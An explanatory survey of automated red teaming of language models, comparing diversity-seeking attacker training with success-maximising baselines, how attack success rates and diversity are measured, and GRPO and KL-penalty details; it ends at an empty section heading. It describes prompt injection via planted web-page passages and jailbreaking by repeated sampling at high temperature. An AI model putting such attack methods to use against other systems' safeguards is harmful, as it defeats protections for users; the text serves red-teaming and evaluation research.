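# Comparing diversity-seeking red-teaming methods with attack-success-maximising baselines

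## Automated red teaming and why attacks are scored on success and diversity

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before someone else does. With language models, the attack is a piece of text, and the fault is a reply that the developer does not want, such as an insult or somebody's private phone number. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) distinguishes manual, automated and mixed forms. People think up the attacks in the manual form, while a second language model writes them in the automated form, which makes it practical to try hundreds of thousands.

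Some developers now use automated red teaming when training their products. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacking model on which the company used as much computing power as on some of its largest post-training runs (tuning after a model's initial training on text). OpenAI then used the model's attacks in training GPT-5.6. OpenAI reports that, on one set of test scenarios, GPT-Red found a working attack against the older GPT-5.1 in 84% of cases, compared with 13% for human red-teamers.

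An attacker can achieve a high success rate by using the same kind of attack every time, so researchers usually score automated attacks on both how often they succeed and how much they differ from one another.

### How the loop works

Automated red teaming has three components. The *target model* is the model under attack. The *attacker*, usually a model but sometimes a search procedure, writes the attacks. The *judge* decides whether an attack succeeded. It can be a classifier, another language model, a person, or a few lines of code that check a reply for a number formatted like a social security number.

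A harmless example shows how the attacker, target and judge work together. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) gives the attacker many *goals*, each a specific undesired behaviour that an attack is meant to elicit. One goal is to get the target to urge its user to exercise every day. Suppose a user asks an assistant, the target, to summarise a web page of train times. The attacker writes a passage for that page to try to make the assistant recommend daily exercise, which the user never asked about. The assistant reads the page, including the passage, and writes its summary. The judge, here a language model, is asked whether the summary urges daily exercise. If it answers yes, the attack has worked.

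The loop described so far doesn't train any model. Reinforcement learning uses it to train the attacker by trial and score, without showing it correct answers. The judge's verdict becomes a number, the *reward* (in the exercise example, the probability that the judge gives to "yes"), and training adjusts the attacker to make high-scoring passages more probable.

*Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) used a typical training loop. For each update, the attacker writes 16 attacks on each of 96 goals, 1,536 in all, and the judge flags each attack as a success or failure. This flag is the only reward. When some attacks on a goal succeed and others fail, training makes the successful ones more likely and the failed ones less likely. The attacker gets no signal from a goal if all 16 attacks on it succeed or all 16 fail.

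An attacker like this, rewarded for success but not for variety, is the *success-maximising baseline* for judging newer methods. Its known weakness is *mode collapse*, in which it converges on a few near-identical attacks. In the exercise example, a passage that poses as a note from the page's editor might happen to work. After enough rounds, nearly every passage is a reworded editor's note, because the reward gives the attacker no reason to try anything else.

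Success is usually summarised as the *attack success rate* (ASR), which can be measured over attacks, as the share of tries that succeed, or over goals, as the share of goals reached by at least one try. The two can differ widely. Suppose an attacker makes ten tries at each of a hundred goals. If it succeeds exactly once on every goal, its ASR is 10% over attacks and 100% over goals. If it succeeds on all ten tries for ten of the goals and never on the rest, both figures are 10%. An ASR of 10% reported without saying how it was measured could therefore describe either attacker.

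### The four methods of 2022

Much of the later work takes its set-up from *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which was motivated by faults that hand-written tests miss. For example, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into sending racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers. The company admitted that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not for that one.

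The target was a chatbot that DeepMind made by giving Gopher, its 280-billion-parameter language model, a written description of how to behave. The attacker was also Gopher, with different instructions. The team trained a much smaller version of Gopher to judge whether replies in a dialogue were offensive. The goal was to draw any offensive reply, and each attack was a single question that could open a conversation.

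Perez and colleagues produced these questions in four ways:

- *Zero-shot prompting* gave the attacker a one-line instruction to list questions one might ask someone, with no examples. The team collected half a million different questions this way.
- *Few-shot prompting* added five of those questions to the instruction as examples, with a strong preference for ones that had drawn offensive replies.
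- *Supervised learning* trained the attacker to imitate the zero-shot questions that had worked. The team went through the data only once, partly to preserve variety.
- *Reinforcement learning* started from the supervised attacker and rewarded it according to how offensive the judge found each reply.

For the last of these, the team added a *KL penalty* to keep the attacker from "collapsing to a single, high-reward generation". This training term discourages the attacker from moving far from its starting model, and the team tried it at three strengths. They measured variety chiefly by Self-BLEU, which scores how much each question's wording overlaps with the others'. A higher score means a more repetitive set.

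| Source of the questions | Offensive replies (%) | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompting | 3.7 | 42.3 | 70.5 |
| Few-shot prompting | 7.7 | 44.3 | 66.8 |
| Supervised learning | 8.7 | 49.8 | 61.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.4 | 13.9 | 51.8 | 60.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.35 | 27.7 | 79.3 | 33.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalty weight 0.3 | 42.3 | 84.4 | 23.3 |
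| Paid human adversaries | 11.7 | 48.5 | 69.1 |

For the 280-billion-parameter attacker, the methods with higher success rates produced less varied questions. All four diversity measures gave the same ranking, with zero-shot prompting the most diverse and reinforcement learning the least at every penalty strength. At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker kept generating one hypothetical that worked on this chatbot.

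The decline was more uneven than the ranking suggests. Under the strongest penalty, 0.4, reinforcement learning was barely more repetitive than supervised learning, and Perez and colleagues judged its questions about as difficult and as varied as the human ones. Most of the decline came at the next setting, 0.35. They saw a range of trade-offs among the methods and did not present repetition simply as a defect. In their view, the more varied methods suited coverage, and those with more successful attacks suited imitating a determined adversary.

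The paper's appendix also reports a result that complicates the trade-off between success and diversity. A smaller attacker, with 7 billion parameters and only few-shot prompting, drew offensive replies 13.4% of the time at a Self-BLEU of 33.7. It nearly matched the success of the mildest reinforcement learning, with far less repetition. The comparison is imperfect because the smaller model's questions overlapped less to begin with, and 36% of the few-shot attacker's questions were themselves offensive, against 13.5% for the reinforcement-learning attacker. Still, these results make it hard to conclude that greater success always means less variety.

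These results are old, and the target was a chatbot made by prompting alone, so its 42% failure rate doesn't indicate how a current model would fare. The pattern still needed to be checked on other models.

*No Offense Taken* (Srivastava, Ahuja and Mukku, 2023) repeated the four methods with GPT-2, a much smaller attacker, against the chatbot BlenderBot, and mostly found the same tradeoff between success and diversity. Reinforcement learning that began from few-shot data drew offensive replies 68.91% of the time, but its attacks were the least varied of any method, with a Self-BLEU of 59.48 and the same sexual word in 83% of lines. Reinforcement learning that began from zero-shot data had a Self-BLEU of 38.81, slightly more varied than few-shot prompting, but drew offensive replies only 4.15% of the time. A plausible explanation is that this attacker never found an attack that worked well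 enough to repeat.

Newer models narrow as well, though less dramatically. In three runs with open models, Tava found that the attacks written for any one goal became 37% to 39% less varied in meaning, while the share of goals on which the first attack worked rose from at most 4% to between 58% and 85%. Some of the drop in variety may come from length, because the attacks grew longer and longer attacks tend to score as more alike. Among attacks of similar length, the drop was roughly 30%. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing interim results, so the results are a little less precise than stated. At the end of training, an automated measure classed between 13% and 21% of attacks on the same goal as near-duplicates, much less repetition than with the old Gopher attacker, which concentrated on a single theme.

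OpenAI argues that as defenders improve during training, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more diverse attacks. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) only partly supports this. In a test with one run per condition, training the target to resist while the attacker trained delayed the narrowing of attacks but did not prevent it.

### Why neither score is enough alone

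Suppose the exercise attacker produces a thousand successful passages, and all of them are editor's notes. The developer has learned of one weakness, and after the first ten or so successes, the rest add almost nothing. If the developer then trains the assistant to ignore editor's notes, the attacker's success rate may drop to zero. The developer could easily conclude that the assistant is safe, when the result shows only that this one trick has stopped working.

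*Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) describes the problem as low coverage, meaning that red teaming misses many prompts that would also have made the target model fail, and so doesn't test it thoroughly. *CoFiBreak* (2026) adds that near-duplicate attacks leave other kinds of failure underrepresented in the data developers use to train safeguards.

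In the Gopher study, Perez and colleagues sorted the roughly 18,000 zero-shot questions that had drawn offensive replies into 100 clusters to work out why the chatbot had failed. In some clusters, the chatbot accepted the objectionable premise of a question. In others, it gave vulgar answers to questions about favourites or embarrassing moments. From these patterns, the team could recommend adding more training examples in which a speaker rejects a premise or declines to answer. Zero-shot generation was their least successful attack method, but it gave them a diagnosis that a set of questions mostly about invisibility could not have provided.

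A varied set of prompts is no better if none of them succeeds as an attack, and such a set is very easy to produce. A request for a soup recipe, a question about tides and a line of nonsense are very different from each other, but none of them is an attack. *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports that existing methods also fail in this way, producing diverse prompts but few successful attacks.

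A long list of varied attacks that all fail does not prove that the target is safe. Perez and colleagues write that if no test case succeeds, there is evidence of low risk on the distribution of cases tested. Other cases may still succeed. In the study by Srivastava and colleagues, BlenderBot gave offensive replies to 1.67% of the zero-shot questions and to 68.91% of the questions from their strongest attacker. A developer with only the first figure would have credited the chatbot for a low rate that was due to a weak attacker.

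Reporting the two scores side by side can still mislead, because variety matters only among the successful attacks. Suppose an attacker uses half its tries on one editor's note that always works and the other half on assorted harmless chatter. Its ASR over attacks is 50% and its attacks look varied overall, yet it has found only one attack that works.

Evaluators also have to decide what should vary. Beutel and colleagues found that an attacker could do well on traditional diversity measures because it pursued many different goals, even though it used only a small set of tactics to reach them.

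A *diversity-seeking method* has an objective or search procedure that explicitly favours attacks that differ from one another. Four families account for much of the work on these methods. Hong and colleagues use *novelty rewards*, which give the attacker extra reward for a prompt that is unlike those it has already written. Beutel and colleagues use *generated attack goals*, where a language model first writes a long and varied list of goals, each with its own question for the judge, and the attacker then trains on all of them. Lee and colleagues use *flow networks*, which train the attacker to produce each attack with a probability proportional to its reward, so two attacks with the same reward should appear equally often. *Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues, 2024) uses an *archive*, a grid of attack categories such as type of harm against style of attack, and keeps the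 most effective attack its search has found for each cell.

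## Deciding what the comparison should show

Papers that propose diversity-seeking methods usually report that the new attacker succeeds about as often as the success-maximising baseline and that its attacks are more varied. Three different claims can rest on that result:

- The *coverage claim* is that the method finds more kinds of failure.
- The *training-data claim* is that its attacks are better material for training a defence.
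- The *worst-case claim* is that it gives a better estimate of how the target would fare against a determined adversary.

The attacker that finds the most kinds of failure may not have the highest success rate. Suppose one attacker has a single trick that works on all 100 goals, while another has 20 tricks that together reach 80 goals. The second has found more kinds of failure, but the first gives the better worst-case estimate because it shows that all 100 goals can be reached. A developer can't tell from either result which set of attacks would make the better training data.

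### What to measure for each claim, and what would refute it

Testing the coverage claim requires a count of *distinct successes*, the different kinds of successful attack that each method finds in the same number of tries, under a stated rule for what counts as different. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports similar counts, including unique confirmed vulnerabilities per unit of time and how many of six threat categories the attacks reached. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which tests AI agents, plots the combinations of risk and strategy covered so far against the number of attacks generated.

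The average distance between attacks is a poor substitute for a count of tactics. By that measure, Tava's first and third training runs ended with almost the same variety, at 64% and 62% of the starting level. Yet 79% of the first run's successes were labelled as one family of tactics, framing the request as fiction or a hypothetical, while the third run's successes were spread over four families, none with more than 32%. The labels are rough, since a program matched each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, but the two runs clearly found different ranges of tactics.

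The coverage claim fails if either the success-maximising baseline or an untrained attacker finds as many kinds of failure as the diversity-seeking method. The untrained attacker may be harder to beat. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) found that successful attacks from an untrained model were, on average, slightly more varied than those from the best of its trained attackers. An untrained attacker succeeds less often, but it can still find many failures with enough tries, as the zero-shot attacker did in the Gopher study.

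To test the training-data claim, a developer would measure how often the target fails after training. They would train one copy of the target on the new method's attacks and another on the same number of the baseline's attacks, then test both copies with attacks from neither source. Both copies also need a test on harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything will resist every attack. If the two copies resist the attacks equally well, the claim fails, however varied the new method's attacks are. A diversity score can't test this claim because it can be calculated without training a defence.

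Testing the worst-case claim requires *best-of-k success*, the share of goals for which at least one of k attempts succeeds. The claim fails if the success-maximising baseline succeeds on as many goals with the same k. In one experiment, Beutel and colleagues took the most effective attack from each series of ten, and the success-maximising attacker and their own diversity-seeking attackers all succeeded 100% of the time. The extra variety brought no visible worst-case gain, but a gain could hardly have appeared with the baseline already at 100%. Tava's runs reached the same ceiling. At the end of training in all three runs, at least one of eight attacks succeeded for every goal, even though some first attacks still failed. A comparison on this claim needs harder goals or a smaller k.

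Variety might still help in the worst case, because different attacks may succeed on different goals. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) examined two families of attack and found that the best single configuration of each failed on prompts where other configurations succeeded. A developer who defends only against the best configuration could leave those prompts exposed.

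### What a success rate estimates

Even when researchers have chosen the right quantity to measure, two published success rates may not be comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40% on the standard one. Those percentages describe the patients in the trial, but doctors use them to estimate survival in a wider population. If the trial had compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the standard one, nobody would accept the result, however many patients took part.

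An attack success rate is an estimate in the same way. Four things fix the quantity that it estimates:

- *Goals*: the population of undesired behaviours from which the test goals come.
- *Success criteria*: what really counts as the undesired behaviour. The judge is only a stand-in for these.
- *Conditions*: what the attacker knows and can do, and how the target is set up.
- *Aggregation*: how the results of individual tries become one result for each goal.

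In the earlier exercise example, the goals might be all the irrelevant instructions that someone could hide in a web page. The criterion is that the summary carries out the hidden instruction. The conditions allow the attacker to write one passage on the page and nothing else, and the aggregation might be one try per goal. If a rival attacker gets ten tries per goal, its success rate estimates a different quantity.

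Chouldechova and colleagues set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. *Conceptual coherence* means that the underlying quantities are worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that the reported rates measure those quantities accurately. A comparison fails the second requirement if the judge makes more mistakes on one attacker's results than on another's, even when everything else matches.

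Much of the confusion about attack success rates comes from how they are aggregated. A rate can be a share of attacks or a share of goals. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) reports roughly one of each: the share of attempted attacks that succeeded and the share of search rounds with at least one success. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that most published "attack" success rates are really shares of goals.

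Rates over goals differ among themselves, too. Suppose a researcher has a set of attack templates and a list of goals. One option is to calculate each template's success rate over all the goals and report the highest:

best single template = max over templates of (average success over goals)

Another is to count a goal as reached if any template works on it:

any template = average over goals of (max success over templates)

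If two templates each work on half the goals and the halves don't overlap, the best single template scores 50% and the two together score 100%. If they work on the same half, both scores are 50%. The gap between the two scores therefore directly measures what a varied set of attacks adds. Chouldechova and colleagues found papers using the name "Top-1" for both scores.

### One try against 392

Their main example concerns *jailbreaking*, which means getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues had compared their method, Generation Exploitation, with an older attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 0.89 for their method and 0.31 for the older one, and concluded that theirs was more effective.

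Chouldechova and colleagues traced where the two numbers came from. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the target model's settings, such as its *temperature*, which controls how randomly it picks words. Huang and colleagues drew 8 responses at each of 49 settings, or 392 responses per request. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and the request counted as a success if the judge passed that response. The older attack refined a string of characters to add to the request over 500 steps, then drew a single response. In effect, 0.89 estimates how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while 0.31 estimates the success rate of a single response.

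The difference is enormous. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all K tries fail with probability (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^392 = 0.98. The scores of 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't show whether Generation Exploitation is the stronger or the weaker method. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer test, which would take 392 of the 500 strings that the older attack produced along the way and count a success if any of them worked.

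They also reran the Generation Exploitation experiment with 49 responses to each request at every setting. On the 13B model, the average success of a single response stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, yet best-of-49 success climbed as the temperature rose. This is possible because the average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. If 20 out of 100 requests always succeed and the other 80 never do, the average is 20%, and 49 tries still succeed on only 20 requests. If every request has a 20% chance on each try, the average is the same, but 49 tries succeed on practically all of them. Raising the temperature moved the results partway from the first pattern towards the second, as more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small one.

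Repeating an unmodified request is a serious rival to any attack that gets many tries. Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, but gave the unmodified requests only one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same 160 requests, unmodified, to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best of the 17 methods had scored 88% on that model, and most had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable, although Chouldechova and colleagues expect the judges to agree on most cases. The 83% figure also doesn't measure danger, because many of the requests were mild, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

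A temperature of 2.0 is also unusually high, but repetition works at ordinary settings as well. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B at a temperature of 0.8, the default in the software they used. With one response per request, the success rate was 0% under all three of their judges. With 100 responses, it was 100%, 80% and 50% under the three judges, and about 42% by an informal reading by hand. The rate depends heavily on the judge, but even the lowest estimate shows that repetition alone can make many requests succeed.

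The number of tries can change which attack works better. In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. One, which makes simple random changes to the text of a request, did worse on the first try but had overtaken the other by the 15th. A worst-case claim is therefore incomplete without the number of tries, k.

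Researchers can work out the whole curve from stored results instead of running a new experiment for each k. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) gives the exact formula. If an attacker made M tries at a goal and s of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k tries contains at least one success is

1 − C(M − s, k) / C(M, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 10 stored tries, 2 successes and k = 3, this gives 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. Averaging over goals gives best-of-k success. The paper warns that the tries must be genuinely different attempts. If the attacker always writes the same text and the target always gives the same reply, ten tries are really one try repeated.

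For values of k too large to run, Feng and colleagues fit a curve to the way success chances vary across goals. From success after n tries, they predict success after a larger number N as

1 − (1 − success after n tries) × (n/N)^α,

where α, estimated from the data, sets how quickly the remaining goals fall. If an attack has reached 60% of goals after 100 tries and α is 0.4, the formula predicts about 84% after 1,000. In their tests, predictions from 100 tries to 1,000 were off by less than two percentage points on average, against about 12 for a simpler method. They stress that the fitted values belong to one set of goals and one combination of attacker, target and judge. A new set of goals needs a new fit.

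### Three kinds of variety

A diversity score is also an estimate, and it depends on which attacks are included. Papers calculate it over all of an attacker's output, over only its successful attacks, or over its attacks on a single goal. The same attacker can look varied on one of these measures and repetitive on another.

An attacker might receive 100 goals and write ten nearly identical editor's notes for each. The whole output would still look varied, because a note about exercise has little in common with a note about talking like a pirate. That variety comes from the list of goals rather than from the attacker.

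An experiment by Beutel and colleagues shows that a list of goals can hide large differences in attackers' style and tactics. They compared four attackers that tried to plant instructions in web pages and other outside text, and scored variety by *embedding distance*, which compares numerical representations of two texts. Over the whole output, the four barely differed, scoring between 0.20 and 0.23, including the untrained attacker. When the researchers removed the part of each representation that reflected the goal, leaving mostly style and tactics, the scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. Repeated training runs varied a good deal, so the exact order of the trained attackers is uncertain.

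*PersonaTeaming* measures variety as the average distance between all pairs of successful prompts. Counting only successful prompts avoids giving credit for harmless ones, and it is the right set for the coverage claim. But the measure still mixes variety of goals with variety of tactics, so an attacker that uses one template for many goals can score well.

Variety among attacks on one goal shows whether an attacker has more than one way of getting the same result. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* measures this variety among successful attacks on each goal, which is the strictest choice but can leave too little data. In Tava's study, the untrained attackers made 624 evaluation attacks on 26 goals and only 20 succeeded, so most goals had no pair of successful attacks to compare. Tava instead compared all valid attacks on each goal. This gave usable figures for 25 of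 the 26 goals, but the measure also includes variety among attacks that failed.

The choice of measure should depend on the claim being tested. A coverage claim needs a measure of variety among successful attacks, with goals and tactics counted separately. A worst-case claim doesn't need a diversity score, because any variety that helps will raise best-of-k success. A claim that one set of attacks is better training data has to be tested on the target after training, though a diversity score can help explain why that set worked better.

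### Attackers with set goals and attackers that choose their own

Some attackers receive a goal for every attack. Others, like those in the Gopher study, may try to elicit any offensive reply. These tasks differ, and the difference affects both scores.

An attacker that chooses its own goals can keep pursuing the easiest one, so its success rate reflects the target's weakest point, whereas an attacker with set goals must also try the hard ones, so its rate reflects the whole list. Chouldechova and colleagues raise a similar objection to comparing success rates across categories of harm, because the requests in one category may be much harder than those in another.

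Beutel and colleagues scored the same attackers in both ways. Their success-maximising baseline, trained only against a general moderation classifier, succeeded 96% of the time by that classifier's standard, but 0% of the time when they checked whether each reply did what the specific goal described. Its reward did not depend on the goals, so training did not teach it to pursue them. Their own attackers, whose reward depended partly on the goals, scored between 79% and 89% on the general standard and between 3% and 15% on the specific one. The baseline therefore ranks first by the general scores and last by the specific scores.

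Diversity scores have the opposite bias, favouring attackers that are given set goals. These attackers start with a varied list of topics, while an attacker that chooses its own goals has to come up with the variety itself. If an attacker with set goals scores higher on diversity over its whole output, the difference may be due more to the list than to the method.

The simplest remedy is to give both attackers the same goals and reward both for reaching them. This doesn't require a diversity reward, since a success-maximising baseline can also work from set goals, as Tava's did. If a method is meant to discover goals nobody listed, both attackers should be free to choose their own, and the researchers should sort the failures into kinds afterwards without knowing which attacker produced them. Best-of-k success over goals won't work in that case, because there is no fixed list of goals from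 which to calculate a share.

### A template for stating the claim

All of these choices are easy to make after seeing the results, when one version of the score happens to favour the new method. Tava's study is an example of making them beforehand. Before training, Tava decided that an attacker would count as having narrowed only if the whole 95% confidence interval for its variety fell below 75% of the starting level. The attacker also had to remain effective, with first-attempt success at least ten percentage points above where it started and no more than 5% of its attacks invalid. At one interim check, a run's variety had fallen to 67% of its starting level, but the interval reached 75.4%, so Tava recorded that the run had not met the criterion. Tava later added a measure that accounted for attack length and labelled it exploratory.

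The template below serves the same purpose for a comparison between attackers. The right-hand column contains example entries for an imaginary coverage claim about the web-page assistant.

| Decide before any run | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The new attacker finds more kinds of failure than the baselines do. |
| Target | One named model version, with fixed instructions and temperature |
| Goals | 200 goals that no attacker saw in training; every attacker receives the same list |
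| Success criterion | The summary carries out the hidden instruction. A named judge model decides, and people check a sample. |
| Conditions | One passage per page, 50 tries per goal, no access to the target's internal workings |
| Aggregation | Distinct successes over all tries; also the share of goals reached in 1, 10 and 50 tries |
| What counts as different | People who don't know which attacker wrote a passage assign it a tactic from a fixed list. |
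| Baselines | A success-maximising attacker, an untrained attacker, and the bare instruction repeated 50 times |
| Smallest gain that matters | 25% more tactics than the best baseline, with the whole 95% interval above that mark |
| Result that would refute the claim | Any baseline finds as many tactics in the same number of tries. |

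## Building the success-maximising baseline

The success-maximising attacker needs to be trained as carefully as the diversity-seeking one, because almost any new method looks good beside a badly trained baseline. Two projects describe their methods in enough detail to copy. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), from Microsoft, trained attackers and targets together and found that the attacks became less diverse. Tava then tried to reproduce this loss of diversity with a simpler reward.

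### The recipe

1. *Choose a starting model.* Both projects used open Qwen models that already followed instructions. They trained a *low-rank adapter*, a small set of extra weights, and left the original weights unchanged. Switching the adapter off brings back the starting model, which the KL penalty needs as its reference.
2. *Write the attacker's prompt.* Tava's prompt states the goal and explains that the task belongs to an authorised safety evaluation. It suggests no tactics, so the attacker has to find its own.
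3. *Sample a group of attacks for each goal.* Both projects used a temperature of 1.0. At a temperature of 0, the attacker would write the same text every time, and the group would contain nothing to compare.
4. *Score each attack.* Send it to the target, and give it a reward of 1 if the judge calls the reply a success and 0 if not.
5. *Update the attacker.* Make the successful attacks more likely and the failed ones less likely, subject to a KL penalty. Then sample new attacks from the updated attacker and repeat.
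6. *Stop by a rule chosen beforehand.* This could be a fixed number of updates, or the point at which success on separate development goals levels off. Tava also wrote rules for abandoning a broken run, for example if more than 20% of its attacks were invalid three times in a row. No run triggered them.

Training a model to attack works much better than just removing its safety training. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that no longer tended to refuse requests. With one message per goal, it succeeded against GPT-4.1 on 22.5% of goals, no better than the ordinary version's 23.3%. After reinforcement learning, the ordinary version reached 79.1%.

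The two projects chose quite different settings:

| Setting | Tava | Bullwinkel and colleagues, attacker-only training |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 7 and 14 billion; Qwen3.5, 9 billion |
| Target | Phi-4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
| Judge during training | A classifier made for the HarmBench test set | GPT-4.1 |
| Reward | Success or failure | A graded success score, plus a half-weight score for the attack's own text |
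| Attacks per goal | 16 | 8, or 4 for attacks over several messages |
| KL weight | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.000005 |
| Length of training | 24 updates of up to 64 small steps | 200 steps |

The KL weights differ by a factor of 20, and the learning rates, which set the size of each training step, by a factor of 40. The description "a GRPO baseline" therefore doesn't identify which attacker a paper's method beat. The rewards differ too, because Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave credit for coherent text that kept to the goal and to a strategy described in the prompt. That reward doesn't favour variety, but an attacker told to follow one strategy may look repetitive for that reason alone. Tava's reward is closer to a pure success-maximising baseline.

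### How GRPO updates the attacker

Most recent attackers use one of two training algorithms. *Proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) usually trains a second network to predict the reward an attack will earn, then reinforces attacks that earn more than predicted. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) drops the second network and compares each attack's reward with the rewards of other attacks in a group that shares the same goal.

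The result of that comparison is the attack's *advantage*:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / (std(r) + η)

Here r_i is the reward of attack i, either 1 or 0. The mean is the group's success rate, so subtracting it makes successes positive and failures negative. Dividing by the standard deviation, std(r), puts groups with different success rates on a similar scale. η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero; Tava used one millionth.

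Suppose 4 of 16 attacks on a goal succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If only one attack succeeds, its advantage is about +3.9. Training therefore reinforces a lone success much more strongly than it reinforces each of four successes, although the lone success may have been luck. In Tava's three co-training runs, groups with a single success accounted for 45% to 66% of all positive advantage during the first three updates.

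The advantage tells training which way to move the attacker. The size of the move depends on a loss, which training tries to make small. For each token (a word or part of a word) in an attack, Tava's loss is

−min(ρA, clip(ρ, 0.8, 1.2) × A) + β(e^δ − δ − 1).

The ratio ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability at the start of the update. If the attack succeeded, A is positive, and raising the token's probability lowers the loss until the token is 1.2 times as likely as before. The clip function then stops the loss from falling further. If the attack failed, lowering the probability reduces the loss only until ρ reaches 0.8. These limits apply to each update separately, so 24 increases of 20% would still make a rare token about 80 times as likely.

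The second half of the loss is the KL penalty, weighted by β. δ is the log of the ratio of the token's probability under the starting model to its current probability. The penalty is zero when the two probabilities match and grows as they move apart. If training has doubled a token's probability, the expression in brackets is about 0.19. At Tava's weight of 0.005, the penalty adds only about 0.001 to the loss, which is a very weak restraint compared with advantages of 1 or more.

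Tava added several safeguards to make technical faults less likely to cause narrowing. Many versions of GRPO divide an attack's loss by its length, which gives tokens in long texts less weight and can push a model towards writing more. Tava divided by a constant, 300, instead. Each update used at most 512 attacks, and the program skipped an update if fewer than 64 attacks had a non-zero advantage. The learning rate rose gradually over the first four steps of each update.

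### What the KL penalty implies

The KL penalty looks like a safeguard for variety, but the mathematics shows how little it protects at the weights people use. Let π(y) be the probability that the trained attacker writes attack y, and π₀(y) the probability that the starting model writes it. R(y) is the attack's expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, that is simply its chance of success. An ideal attacker would maximise

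Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The first sum is the attacker's average success rate. The second is the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the attacker has moved from its starting model. The probabilities must add up to 1, which a standard method handles by adding a constant, λ. At the maximum, every attack then satisfies

R(y) − β(log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1) + λ = 0.

Since β and λ are the same for every attack, rearranging gives

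π(y) = π₀(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This short proof appears in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026). The ideal attacker keeps the starting model's probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that grows exponentially with success.

Take two attacks that the starting model is equally likely to write. One succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%. After ideal training, the first is exp(0.3 / β) times likelier than the second:

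| KL weight β | How many times likelier the stronger attack becomes | Uses of the weaker attack in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 426 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 269 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 47 |
| 0.04 | 1,800 | fewer than 1 |
| 0.005 | about 10^26 | none |

An attack that works 60% of the time reveals a serious weakness that a developer would want to know about, but at β = 0.005 the ideal attacker would never produce it. At that setting, an attack that works 90% of the time would be about seven times more likely to appear than one that works 89% of the time. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) describes the same effect in image generation, where a low β turns small differences in reward into large differences in probability.

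*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output that the starting model can produce keeps a probability above zero. That is true, but the probability can still be too small for the output to appear in practice. Tava's three co-training runs produced 110,592 training attacks in total, so an attack with a probability of one in 10^26 would not have appeared.

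When two attacks succeed equally often, the exponential factor is the same for both, so their relative probabilities stay as they were in the starting model, by a theorem in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025). Suppose the starting model writes 99 editor's notes for every fake footnote, and both always work. The ideal attacker will still write 99 notes per footnote, whatever the KL weight. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) conclude in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a low KL weight combined with equal rewards tends to specify a single-peaked target distribution. Even perfect training on that objective would then produce little variety. Some of a baseline's repetition may therefore come from its starting model, which is a good reason to measure the starting model's variety as well.

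Another problem arises when every attack either always works or never does. As β shrinks, the formula removes the failures and leaves the working attacks in their original proportions, which could be a varied set. But a real model may be unable to represent that exact distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that training then drifts towards a distribution it can represent, concentrated on a few attacks that nearly always succeed. This prediction is qualitative, but it suggests that a small β could cause collapse even when the formula's exact solution is varied.

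### Where GRPO departs from the ideal

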